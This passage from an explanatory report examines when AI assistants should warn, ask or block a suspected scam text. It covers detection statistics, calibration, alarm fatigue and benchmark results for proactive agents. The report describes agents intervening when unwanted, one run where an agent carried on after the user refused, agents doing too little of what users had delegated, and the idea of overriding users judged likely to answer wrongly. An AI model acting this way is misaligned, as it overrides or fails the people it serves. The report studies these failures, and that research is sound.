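A warning disrupts people more at some moments than at others. *Souffleur* (2026) summarises research finding that people often took many minutes to return to a task after an alert, and that they finished interrupted work faster but with more stress. For programmers, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixing and 30 to 60 minutes for design or security work.

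Horvitz's framework assigns a larger penalty to unwanted help when the user is concentrating, which raises the threshold for action. This made sense for LookOut because its actions put a window in front of the user, but a silent block doesn't interrupt anyone. Suppose the user is driving or giving a talk, and any warning or question carries an extra penalty of 4 units, whether or not the text is a scam. The threshold for a warning then rises from 1.4% to 7%, as one would hope, but the threshold for blocking falls from 63% to 48%. If the extra penalty is more than about 12 units, the assistant never warns or asks, and goes straight from silence to blocking at 17%. A busy user would get fewer interruptions but more blocked contacts, probably without having wanted that trade.

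A less drastic remedy is to hold the warning until the user is free. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed weighing the harm from delay against the disruption from interrupting. The delay may be short. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 office workers, which lasted 43 seconds on average. In a week of email for two people, they found that holding alerts for up to four minutes would have cut those arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. The participants were at desktop computers, and some defined "busy" by their own rules, so the numbers may not apply to phones. Someone absorbed in another task usually isn't reading the scam text either, so a warning that appears when they open it would reach them in time.

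### Who decides what a mistake costs?

An assistant can easily calculate which response is best once it has been told how bad each outcome would be, but nobody gives it those values for a text message. Dong and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but they had set the stakes in advance. For instance, they made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game.

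The developer is the obvious candidate to set these costs, but it has its own interests. The bank in Elkan's example is liable for fraud, so it loses its own money. An assistant's developer typically doesn't lose the user's savings to a missed scam or the messages hidden by a false block, and it may worry more about whichever mistake produces angrier reviews. A table of the user's losses also leaves out Bob, the contact with the new number, who loses something too when the assistant blocks him.

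LookOut let users set either the values or the two thresholds directly. That respects differences between people, though few users could say whether they want blocking to start at 63% or 78%. The loss of 15 for asking about a real scam is based on the assumption that most users will agree to the block. For someone who tends to believe scammers, a loss of 40 might be more realistic. Asking is then worse than warning at every probability, so the assistant should warn up to about 43% and block above that. Under this method, the assistant should therefore override people most readily when they seem likely to give the wrong answer, which some of them would reasonably resent.

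It is also unclear whether stolen money and annoyance belong on the same scale. In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid different interruptions in different situations, and report that users were comfortable answering. Their system then averaged those amounts over its estimates of what the user was doing. So a common scale is possible in practice, at least for office alerts. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, so a rich user may offer more than a poor one to avoid the same interruption.

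Repeated false warnings also do more harm than the table counts. At the 1.4% threshold, a warning is worth giving even if about 70 out of 71 such warnings are false. The table counts one unit of annoyance for each, but by the fiftieth the user has probably stopped reading them, so a warning about a real scam no longer helps. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) score assistants that guide people through physical tasks by how much time the assistants save. Because the consequences of a wrong intervention are hard to foresee, they apply a separate, strict penalty for it instead of estimating its exact harm.

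### What a fixed rule offers instead

A rule such as "never block without asking" would spare a developer much of this analysis, but it would increase the expected loss from near-certain scams. When the probability of a scam is 95%, the table gives an expected loss of 14.4 for asking and 5.75 for blocking, so the rule adds almost 9 units each time.

A fixed rule protects against bad probability estimates. Suppose that only 40% of the messages the assistant rates at 95% are really scams. Blocking them then leads to an average loss of 14 units, compared with 7.8 for asking, so the fixed rule does better than a calculation that relies on the 95% estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. A fixed rule is also easy to explain. If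 users know that the assistant never blocks anyone on its own, they don't have to wonder whether it is the reason a friend has gone quiet.

Experiments on asking questions provide some support for simple limits. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks and measured how much of the user's attention the models' questions took up. Each question counted for more if it was hard to read or unnecessary.

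| Policy | Task score | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Gate based on the value of information | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Cap of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |

The cap halved the demand on the user's attention and modestly lowered the task score. The gate, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from Dong and colleagues' method, lowered the score less but didn't reduce the demand on attention. Which policy is better depends on how much a user values being left alone. Neither study directly tests unprompted help, because in both the user had asked for something. Still, the result suggests that a sound formula can lose much of its advantage when a language model has to estimate the quantities in it. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort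 increased, whether or not the questions would have helped.

The two approaches can also be combined. Tang and colleagues use permission to limit which options the assistant may consider. If they counted a lack of permission as a loss instead, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh it. The assistant then picks the option with the lowest expected loss among those the user has authorised. Under the table's thresholds, an assistant that isn't authorised to block still stays silent below 1.4%, warns from there up to 11.8%, and asks about everything above that.

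How much harm this restriction does depends on what can happen before the user answers. A sleeping user can't approve a block, but they can't tap the link in the scam text either, so waiting until morning does little harm. The delay matters more when the attacker no longer needs the user's help, for instance when they already have the password and are trying to log in to the bank account.

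## Why can an accurate detector still raise mostly false alarms?

Scams make up a small share of the messages most people receive, so a detector that rarely misjudges a harmless message can still raise more false alarms than true ones. If 50 of 10,000 messages are scams (a base rate of 0.5%), a detector that catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag about 47 scams and 100 harmless messages. Only about 32% of the flagged messages would be scams (the detector's precision), even though it would classify 99% of all messages correctly.

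For someone who receives 50 messages a day, that means a false alarm every other day and a true one about every four days. Under the loss table in the previous section, a 32% chance of a scam justifies asking the user but not blocking the sender. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and the detector still caught 95% of scams, only about 10 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise to about 83%, and blocking would be the better choice. Catching all 50 scams while still flagging 1% of harmless messages would raise precision only to 33%.

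### How the base rate limits precision

Bayes' theorem gives the precision of any detector. If b is the base rate, d is the share of scams the detector catches and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

An alert is strong evidence of a scam, but scams are so rare that most alerts are still false. Before the alert, the odds that a message is a scam are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A scam is 95 times as likely as a harmless message to trigger the detector, so an alert raises the odds to 95 to 199, which is a probability of about 32%.

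The same detector would look much better in a typical test. If half the test messages were scams, its precision would be 99%, compared with 9% on a phone where one message in 1,000 is a scam.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. In the example, the network logs a million records a day, and two break-ins affect about 20 of them. Even if the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

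Somebody also has to check the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, considered an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of network traffic a day and uses a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets. If each analyst checked 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. An assistant's user gets far fewer alerts but has to check them alone.

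A developer can also improve precision by checking fewer harmless messages, for example by skipping messages from saved contacts, as WhatsApp's and Google's detectors do. Suppose contacts send 8,000 of the 10,000 messages and none of the scams. The detector then checks only 1,950 harmless messages and, at the same 1% rate, wrongly flags about 20. Precision rises to 71% with no change to the model. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a stranger's harmless message looks more like a scam than a friend's does. If most of the false alarms already came from strangers, skipping contacts would remove few of them.

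### Moving the threshold

The developer chooses how high a message's score must be to raise an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more scams but flags more harmless messages. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of scams caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

The table shows four points on one such curve, assuming that the scores of scams and of harmless messages follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to match the detector above.

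| Alert threshold | Scams caught, of 50 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,950 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 or 50 | 498 | 9% |
| As in the example | 47 or 48 | 100 | 32% |
| High | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| Very high | 30 | 1 | 97% |

With this detector, a developer can cut the false alarms from 100 to 10 only by missing about seven more scams. To make the same cut while still catching 95% of scams, the developer needs better evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or a record of which numbers the bank has used before. Better evidence separates the scores of scams from those of legitimate messages more clearly, so the developer can reduce both kinds of error at once.

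Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, describe a system that warns drivers about vehicles hidden behind a building. It detects the sound of approaching engines and tyres and checks whether a vehicle is visible on camera there. It matched an earlier system's detection rate with 42% fewer false alarms. Xu and Sankar set the threshold to catch as many hazards as possible while keeping false alarms within a limit that drivers could tolerate. For a phone user who gets 50 messages a day, a limit of one false alarm a month would require a false-positive rate of about 0.07%.

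Better context seems to help general assistants too. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small model that decides when an assistant should offer help and picks out the files, apps and web pages relevant at that moment. Precision rose for all 14 language models they paired it with. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, recall, roughly the share of needs that the assistant met, also rose, from 71% to over 97%. A score that combines precision and recall rose by an average of 16.7 points, but adding the timing decision to a system that already had the context and the new prompt contributed only 3.2 points.

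A precision figure can also mislead a developer who is deciding when to block, because it averages over all alerts, and those just above the threshold are much less likely to be real than the rest. In the "high" row, 80% of alerts are real, but a message that barely crosses the threshold has about a 29% chance of being a scam. Blocking every message in that row would be a mistake, even though 80% is well above the 63% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. The assistant should instead apply the loss table to each message's own probability. With this detector, it would handle the 10,000 messages as follows.

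| Response | Scams | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 35 | 3 |
| Ask | 9 | 22 |
| Warn | 4 | 97 |
| Stay silent | 2 | 9,828 |

Most of the false alarms are warnings, which individually do the least harm. But the user would see 97 false warnings and only four real ones.

### Is an 80% chance really 80%?

Sorting messages this way requires calibrated probabilities, and a ROC curve can't show whether a detector's probabilities are calibrated. If a developer halved every score, the ranking and the curve would stay the same, but a message that should score 80% would score 40%.

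To measure calibration, researchers group messages by their predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share that turned out to be scams. If a detector gave 100 messages a probability of about 80% and only 60 were scams, it was overconfident by about 20 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps and gives larger groups more weight. Xu and Sankar report an error of 0.034, or an average gap of 3.4 percentage points.

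When threats are rare, a detector can have a low average calibration error even if its alerts greatly overstate the danger. Suppose the detector in the main example gave each of its 147 alerts a 95% probability of being a scam and gave every other message an accurate probability close to zero. Only 32% of the alerts are scams, so the detector would overstate the danger by 63 points among its alerts, but by less than one point on average across all 10,000 messages. A developer therefore has to check calibration separately among the messages that might lead to an intervention.

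A developer can often fix poor calibration by checking how often each score corresponds to a real scam, using messages the detector wasn't trained on, and adjusting the probabilities to match. *PRISM*, the system for proactive agents that uses a cost-based threshold, applies a simple version called temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions more or less extreme by the same factor. This cut the share of its interventions that were unwarranted from 25.2% to 22.9%. But recalibration can't help a detector that gives scams and harmless messages similar scores.

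When a model's probability estimates are poor, a threshold calculated from the relative harm of false alarms and misses can do worse than an arbitrary one. In another *PRISM* test, on a model without the special training or the scaling, a fixed threshold of 50% gave 92% recall and 72% precision. The calculated threshold gave 39% recall and 60% precision.

A detector can also lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose it learned its probabilities from a test set in which half the messages were scams, and it gives a new message an 80% chance of being a scam, or odds of 4 to 1. On a phone where only 0.5% of messages are scams, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 199, or about 2%. A developer who knows the phone's base rate can easily correct for this, but that rate differs between users and can jump when a new scam campaign begins.

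People also use "calibrated" more loosely to mean having good judgement about when to act. *PRISM* uses it in both senses, and describes proactivity as "calibrated control". An assistant can be calibrated in one sense without the other. It might correctly estimate a 40% chance of a scam and still block the sender, or reliably ask at sensible moments without estimating a probability.

### Two meanings of "false-alarm rate"

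Axelsson's article defines the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, also called the false-positive rate. *Proactive Agent* (2024), which introduced the ProactiveBench test of unprompted suggestions, instead uses "false alarm" for the share of suggestions that were unwanted, or one minus precision. GPT-4o, for example, had a precision of 48.15% and a false-alarm figure of 51.85%. Liu and colleagues use the same benchmark and definition, as does *PRISM*.

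The scam detector in the main example has a false-alarm rate of 1% by Axelsson's definition (the share of harmless messages that set it off) and 68% by the other (the share of alarms that are false). A reader who mistook the 68% for a false-positive rate would expect about 6,700 harmless messages to set it off instead of 100. Estimating the two rates also requires different data, and the counts from WhatsApp's Scam Alert are enough to estimate only the second.

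Erbacher found several further definitions in security papers. Some papers used the term for the share of attacks that raised no alarm, and one comparison of figures from other papers overlooked the differences in their formulas. In weather research, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) reported that 10 of 26 articles that used either term did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The article was a correction to earlier work in which its authors had mixed up the two terms.

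### Do people stop listening?

Designers of safety alarms usually set the threshold low to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the likely result, the "cry wolf" effect, in which people trust the system less after many false alarms and respond more slowly or not at all. Axelsson suggested, based on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

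This could make a detector that misses more scams the safer one. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments by Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. If phone users did the same and judged that likelihood correctly, they would act on about a third of the alerts from the detector with 32% precision and escape about 15 of the 50 scams. At the "high" threshold, the detector catches fewer scams, but users would act on 80% of its alerts and escape about 33.

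Hospitals call this problem alarm fatigue. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that recorded 950 to 987 alarms per intensive-care patient per day. About 71% were valid and 15% were false, so nurses can be overwhelmed even when most alarms are technically correct. Likewise, a warning about an obvious scam that the user was about to delete counts as warranted but still takes up their attention. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before receiving a manual on handling them and 47% afterwards. Their other responses included silencing or ignoring the alarm without checking its cause.

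Some people respond to repeated false alarms by switching the alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes a fishing boat that was lost off Scotland in April 2016. False flood alarms had repeatedly woken the crew, so they deactivated the system. The boat then flooded, and three of the crew drowned.

Research on tornado warnings is less clear. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies by county, so researchers can compare how people respond in counties with higher and lower false alarm rates.

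- Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a warning. A county's actual share of false alarms predicted whether they had taken protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. Trainor and colleagues also cite an analysis by Simmons and Sutter that linked high shares of false alarms to a 29–40% higher likelihood of deaths and injuries.
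- Lim and colleagues ran four surveys with over 4,000 people in the south-eastern US and found no link between the actual share of false alarms and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

These surveys can't establish what caused what. People who take tornadoes seriously may both shelter more often and notice more of the false alarms. Tornadoes can also kill, so sheltering may seem worthwhile even when the warning is probably wrong. People would be more likely to ignore a warning about a fake delivery fee.

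Ignoring a poor alarm can even help. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored the warning sounds at both high and low reliability. It also cites a study in which drivers did better with false alarms than with perfect alarms. Drivers who had learned to ignore the system relied on it less, so missed hazards affected them less. Similarly, a phone user who rarely sees a false alarm might start to treat silence as proof that a message is safe.

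Research on phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted organisation to steal information, suggests that people also miss or ignore warnings for reasons besides false alarms. *Personalized Guidelines for Design, Implementation and Evaluation of Anti-phishing Interventions* (Sarker, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2023) reviews 69 studies and industry publications on phishing training, browser warnings and similar measures. The problems it lists include badly placed warnings, designs that differ between browsers and phones, and human factors such as complacency and fatigue. A developer who sees users clicking past warnings therefore can't assume that false alarms are the cause.

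Some organisations deliberately accept false alarms. In *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, a field experiment on phishing, a government ministry told its staff to report any doubtful email. Its security department considered a needless report much less serious than a successful attack, and reported no problem with the number of mistaken reports. But those reports went to specialists, whereas an assistant that asks about a doubtful text leaves the user to deal with it.

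The wording of a warning may also affect whether people keep heeding it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying mainly when alerts sound like yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk. By that reasoning, after two flagged messages turn out to be harmless, users should trust "about one in three messages like this is a scam" more than "this is a scam."

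### Evidence from programming assistants

Experiments with programmers show how people react when an AI assistant interrupts them. Most of the interruptions offer help rather than warn about a threat, but users still have to decide whether each one deserves their attention.

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students programming tasks. Each student used an ordinary chat assistant and one of three proactive versions for 20 minutes each. The "persistent" version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20 and showed five at a time instead of three.

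| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the code changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

Students did better with all three versions, but fewer than half preferred the persistent one, which some called distracting or annoying. A developer who measured only the tests passed would have missed that annoyance. Students with the persistent version opened more of its suggestions and copied fewer into their code than students with the standard version, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

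The persistent version also lacked some of the prompts that guided the others, so frequency may not explain the whole drop in preference. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the students' code, so some of the benefit may have come from context rather than from the assistant speaking first.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of another assistant with 18 programmers. They understood its responses faster when it could start helping by itself than when it waited for a request, but it disrupted their work and they found it harder to tell what it was doing. A third version, which had its own visible cursor and could attach conversations to particular lines of code, was much less disruptive. This suggests that people mind an intervention less when they can see what the assistant is doing, which is a reason against silent blocking.

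### When the assistant blocks the wrong message

Scam losses are much easier to document than the harm from wrongly blocked messages. Singapore could count over 4 billion Singapore dollars in losses because victims notice that their money is gone and many report it. Someone who never sees a message from a clinic or an employer may assume that nobody wrote. Comparing recorded losses would therefore make blocking look safer than it is.

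If a million people each receive 50 messages a day, an assistant that blocked every flagged message would wrongly block about 50,000 a day, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These mistakes would probably cluster, because organisations send the same text to many people. A detector that misjudges a clinic's appointment reminder once will probably misjudge it for most of the clinic's patients.

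Blocking can still be worthwhile when the assistant is confident. In the sorted example, the assistant blocked 35 scams and three harmless messages. Under the loss table, asking about all 38 would have been better only if each wrongful block did at least about 130 units of harm, compared with 100 for a scam that gets through. But this result depends on the assistant's confidence being well calibrated. If the same group contained ten harmless messages instead of three, the break-even point would fall to about 38 units, and blocking a hospital message could easily do more harm than that.

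Developers may also face more pressure to avoid missed threats than wrongful blocks. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* cites the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano, which observers later judged justified even though the feared eruption never happened. Failures to warn before other eruptions drew lasting criticism. The imbalance could be even greater for a messaging assistant, because many wrongful blocks would go unnoticed.

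## How well do current models judge when to step in?

The detector in the last section's main example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages. General-purpose models do far worse in tests of when to step in, intervening in about 17% to over 90% of cases where they should stay silent, depending on the model and the test. These cases are usually harder than the family chat and delivery notices in an ordinary inbox, because test designers look for moments when help would seem plausible. Some models also do nothing when they should act.

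### A phone whose owner has habits

KnowU-Bench contains 192 tasks, 64 of which are proactive, meaning that nobody tells the agent what to do. Chen and colleagues created these 64 by running 16 situations, including the suspicious text, for each of four invented users.

The agent has to use the activity log in its prompt to work out what the user would want. For instance, the researcher's log shows him browsing new AI papers at about 8:30 on several mornings, which the agent should recognise as a routine. The main tests add roughly 25% more entries, all meaningless, such as accidental taps, advertisements and scam messages. Only the user simulator has access to a separate profile of the user's habits and preferences. Automatic checks then inspect the result, for example whether the alarm is off or whether the agent carried on after a refusal.

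The table compares the proactive tasks with tasks in which the user says exactly what to do, for six of the 11 models.

| Model | Stated tasks, easy | Stated tasks, hard | Proactive tasks, easy | Proactive tasks, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 70.8% | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.3% | 12.5% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% | 20.8% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
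| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 100% | 29.2% | 17.9% | 22.2% |

Being good at operating a phone doesn't make a model good at judging when to operate it. MAI-UI-8B completed every easy task that the user spelled out but only about a fifth of the proactive ones. More surprisingly, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, completed just one in eight of the hard tasks that the user spelled out, yet had the best score of any model on the hard proactive tasks.

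A likely explanation is that doing nothing is often the right answer. Chen and colleagues report three further rates that help separate judgement from inactivity. The Act rate measures how often an agent intervenes when it should, the Silent rate how often it holds back when it should, and the Stop rate how often it gives up after the user says no. Sonnet had the highest Act rate, at 70.8%. Qwen3.5-397B had a respectable overall score, with the highest Silent rate (73.7%) and a Stop rate of 75.0%, but it acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action.

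### What Sonnet's failures show

Chen and colleagues reviewed all of Sonnet's failed proactive runs by hand and attributed 60% to unwarranted intervention, 20% to false passivity, 15% to trouble with the interface and 5% to acting after a refusal. On the project's website, they call over-triggering the dominant failure.

The success rates imply that Sonnet failed only 20 of the 64 tasks. The percentages therefore represent 12 unwarranted interventions, four cases of passivity, three interface failures and one run in which the agent ignored a refusal. If unwarranted intervention and passivity were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about one time in 13. The runs also aren't independent, since each situation appears four times.

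Sonnet probably leaned towards acting by less than its three-to-one ratio of failures suggests, because more tasks seem to have called for restraint than for intervention. Its figures fit a split of 40 tasks to 24. Its Act rate would then be 17 out of 24, with the four passive runs and three interface failures making up the other seven. This split is an inference, and the other models' rates fit it only roughly. If it is about right, Sonnet wrongly stepped in on 30% of the tasks that called for restraint and was wrongly passive on 17% of those that called for action.

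The same split implies that an agent that never acted would pass about 40 of the 64 tasks, or 62.5%, assuming that silence also counts as success in the tasks where the user would refuse. That would put it level with Seed 2.0 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B and ahead of seven of the other nine models. Only Sonnet and Qwen3.5-9B would beat it, both narrowly.

KnowU-Bench counts an intervention as warranted when the user's hidden profile contains a matching habit. In one failed run, the agent did nothing at 8:10 in the morning, when the grandmother usually checks the Beijing weather. This is a fair test of whether an agent has learned someone's routine, but it doesn't test whether the agent prevents harm. An assistant could be marked wrong for shielding a user who has never blocked a scammer, even though that user may need the help most. A high score on KnowU-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model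 would protect people from fraud.

### Voice agents that interrupt

A voice agent hears the conversation around its user and has to decide whether to speak. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduced ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 audio samples. The agent should step in on about half of them. Language models wrote the conversations, and speech software voiced them.

In two of the four tasks, the user has already told the agent to listen for a topic or a sound, such as an alarm, so the agent is closer to following a standing instruction. The other two require more initiative. In one, the agent has to notice an intention that the user never states as a request. In the other, it has to interrupt when someone contradicts the records on the user's phone.

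The overall results below cover four models. Xu and colleagues also ran three of them in a mode where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Share of real occasions missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 5.9% | 86.6% |
| Step-Audio-R1, with reasoning | 12.4% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| Mimo-Audio | 50.9% | 25.5% |
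| Mimo-Audio, with reasoning | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 38.2% | 37.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that over-triggering is widespread. Step-Audio-R1 without reasoning certainly fits that description, since it spoke up almost regardless of the input. The other results in the table are more mixed. Mimo-Audio without reasoning missed half of the occasions when it should have stepped in, and Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, the second most accurate configuration, also had more misses than false triggers.

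The contradiction task most resembles checking a scam text, since an assistant could similarly compare the supposed bank's claims with the phone's records. In this task, reasoning cut Step-Audio-R1's false-positive rate from 96.1% to 8.3%, though the share of contradictions it caught also fell, from 87.8% to 73.9%. In the sound task, reasoning made false alarms more common for all three models, with Mimo-Audio's false-positive rate rising from 10.7% to 53.3%. Reasoning seems to help most when the model has evidence to compare, which is encouraging for an assistant that can look up the bank's earlier messages.

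### Timing help during real work

Scripted conversations may leave out what makes timing hard in practice. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses more than 500 hours of real computer use collected from volunteers, mostly students. It counts each moment when a volunteer turned to an AI tool as one when a proactive assistant should have offered help. A model sees the previous five minutes of activity and decides whether the user needs help now. For the cases where the answer is no, the researchers chose moments that looked similar and left out easy ones, such as periods of inactivity.

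With a plain prompt, the six models caught between 81% and 97% of the moments when people wanted help, but their precision was only 51% to 61%. People wanted help in about half of the test moments, so a program that always offered it would catch every one with a precision of about 50%. The most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. Its results imply that it offered help in about 52% of the moments when people didn't want it, and those of Qwen3-VL-Plus imply about 91%.

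The models judge poorly when to step in, but this is hard to see from the score that combines precision and recall. They scored between 66% and 70% on it, while a program that always offers help would score 67%. A developer who looked only at that score could mistake constant interruption for moderate skill.

Small changes to the prompt could also reverse a model's behaviour. When Tang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL-8B went from catching 94.4% of the moments when it should have stepped in to catching 17.1%, and its accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 85.7% to 99.0%, but it also wrongly intervened even more often. A finding that a model is "too eager" may therefore apply only to the prompt used in the test.

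The recordings also show that the volunteers used AI tools in bursts, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. When a language model chose from the same possible moments, it spaced its interventions much more evenly. An assistant like that would interrupt during the long quiet stretches and fall behind when the user needed several things at once.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on 741 examples of real behaviour from the recordings raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%.

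This definition of the right moment suits office work, where people usually know that they are stuck. It would fail for fraud, because someone who believes the text from the supposed bank sees no reason to ask an AI tool about it. The definition would then count the moment when they most need a warning as one when the assistant should have kept quiet.

### Warnings before a car crash

The clearest reports of models intervening too little come from tests on video. In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that watch a video as it unfolds and repeatedly choose whether to speak. In one task, the user asks for a warning if a collision seems likely, and the model then watches footage from a moving car. As in ProVoice-Bench, the user has set the task, but the model must decide when to speak.

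Four of the models were specially trained to speak up during live video. Of these, MMDuet2 gave no warning in any of the 100 annotated time windows, and JoyAI-VL-Interaction gave none in 79. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but the results table gives MMDuet2 a score of zero.) Cui and colleagues suspect that such models learn to keep quiet because their training data contains far more silence than speech.

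That explanation fits MMDuet2 better than JoyAI-VL-Interaction. Cui and colleagues score the models in two ways, only one of which gives credit for a warning before the annotated moment. JoyAI-VL-Interaction scored 51 out of 100 by that method and about 20 by the other. It must therefore have warned early in at least 31 of the videos, so many of its "missed" windows were warnings that came too soon.

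Models without special training can also be too quiet. The other eight were general models that Cui and colleagues adapted for live video. As a group they tended to repeat themselves, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B responded three or more times in 53 of the accident windows. But Qwen3.5-9B, one of the eight, missed 82% of the windows, and counting early warnings didn't improve its score. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model overall, gave no response in 37% of the accident windows.

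Cui and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on extra examples, giving more weight to speech or silence, whichever was rarer in the data. Its accident score rose from 42 to 88 with credit for early warnings, but only from 31 to 33 without it, so the model had mostly learned to warn early. That may be right for a driver, but an assistant that did the same with text messages would warn users about harmless messages from strangers.

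### Choosing how far to go

These tests mostly treat stepping in as a yes-or-no choice. Oh and colleagues also examined whether agents choose the degree of intervention the user prefers. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, has ten scenarios that each run for seven to ten simulated days, with errands such as buying a monitor or rebooking a flight. Each scenario has three versions of the user: the Reviewer, who wants to approve changes; the Operator, who delegates specified actions; and the Planner, who falls in between. The agent has to learn the user's preferences from what they say and how they react.

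Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each with up to three harnesses, the software through which a model uses its tools and memory. They ran each of the 23 resulting configurations 90 times. Claude Opus 5 came first, but it matched the user's preferred degree of intervention only 52.4% of the time, averaged across two harnesses. The other models averaged between 39% and 51%.

More capable models gave much better help, but they weren't much better at choosing how far to step in. Opus 5 averaged 65 out of 100 for the quality of its help and the tiny Qwen 3.5 2B about 21, yet they were only ten percentage points apart in matching the degree of intervention users preferred. The main tests ran with reasoning off, but the pattern held with it on. GPT-5.6 Sol's quality score rose from 50 to 59 at the highest reasoning effort, while its match with users' preferences stayed between 51% and 54% at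 every level.

In many of the mismatches, the agents did too little. When the user had delegated an action, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and Opus 5 made none in 46%. Weak models may have failed partly because they couldn't use the tools, but that explanation is less convincing for Opus 5. A user who has told such an assistant to block obvious scams might find that it only made suggestions.

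Automatic scoring can easily miss errors in how strongly a model intervenes. When Oh and colleagues had language models rate how trustworthy each agent seemed, Opus 5 averaged 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the wrong degree of intervention almost half the time.

### What people think of newer models

*HALO* (October 2026) includes some more recent models. Twenty human annotators assessed 8,000 responses from ten models, deciding whether each was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong with it. The table shows results for five of the models. Each figure is a share of all of that model's responses.

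| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Too early | Went too far | Wrongly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 0.1% |

Across all ten models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early, went too far, or both. The two best models, Gemini and Opus, avoided many of these errors by staying silent far more often, but roughly a quarter of Gemini's silences and a fifth of Opus's were mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B was hardly ever silent, so it never made this mistake.

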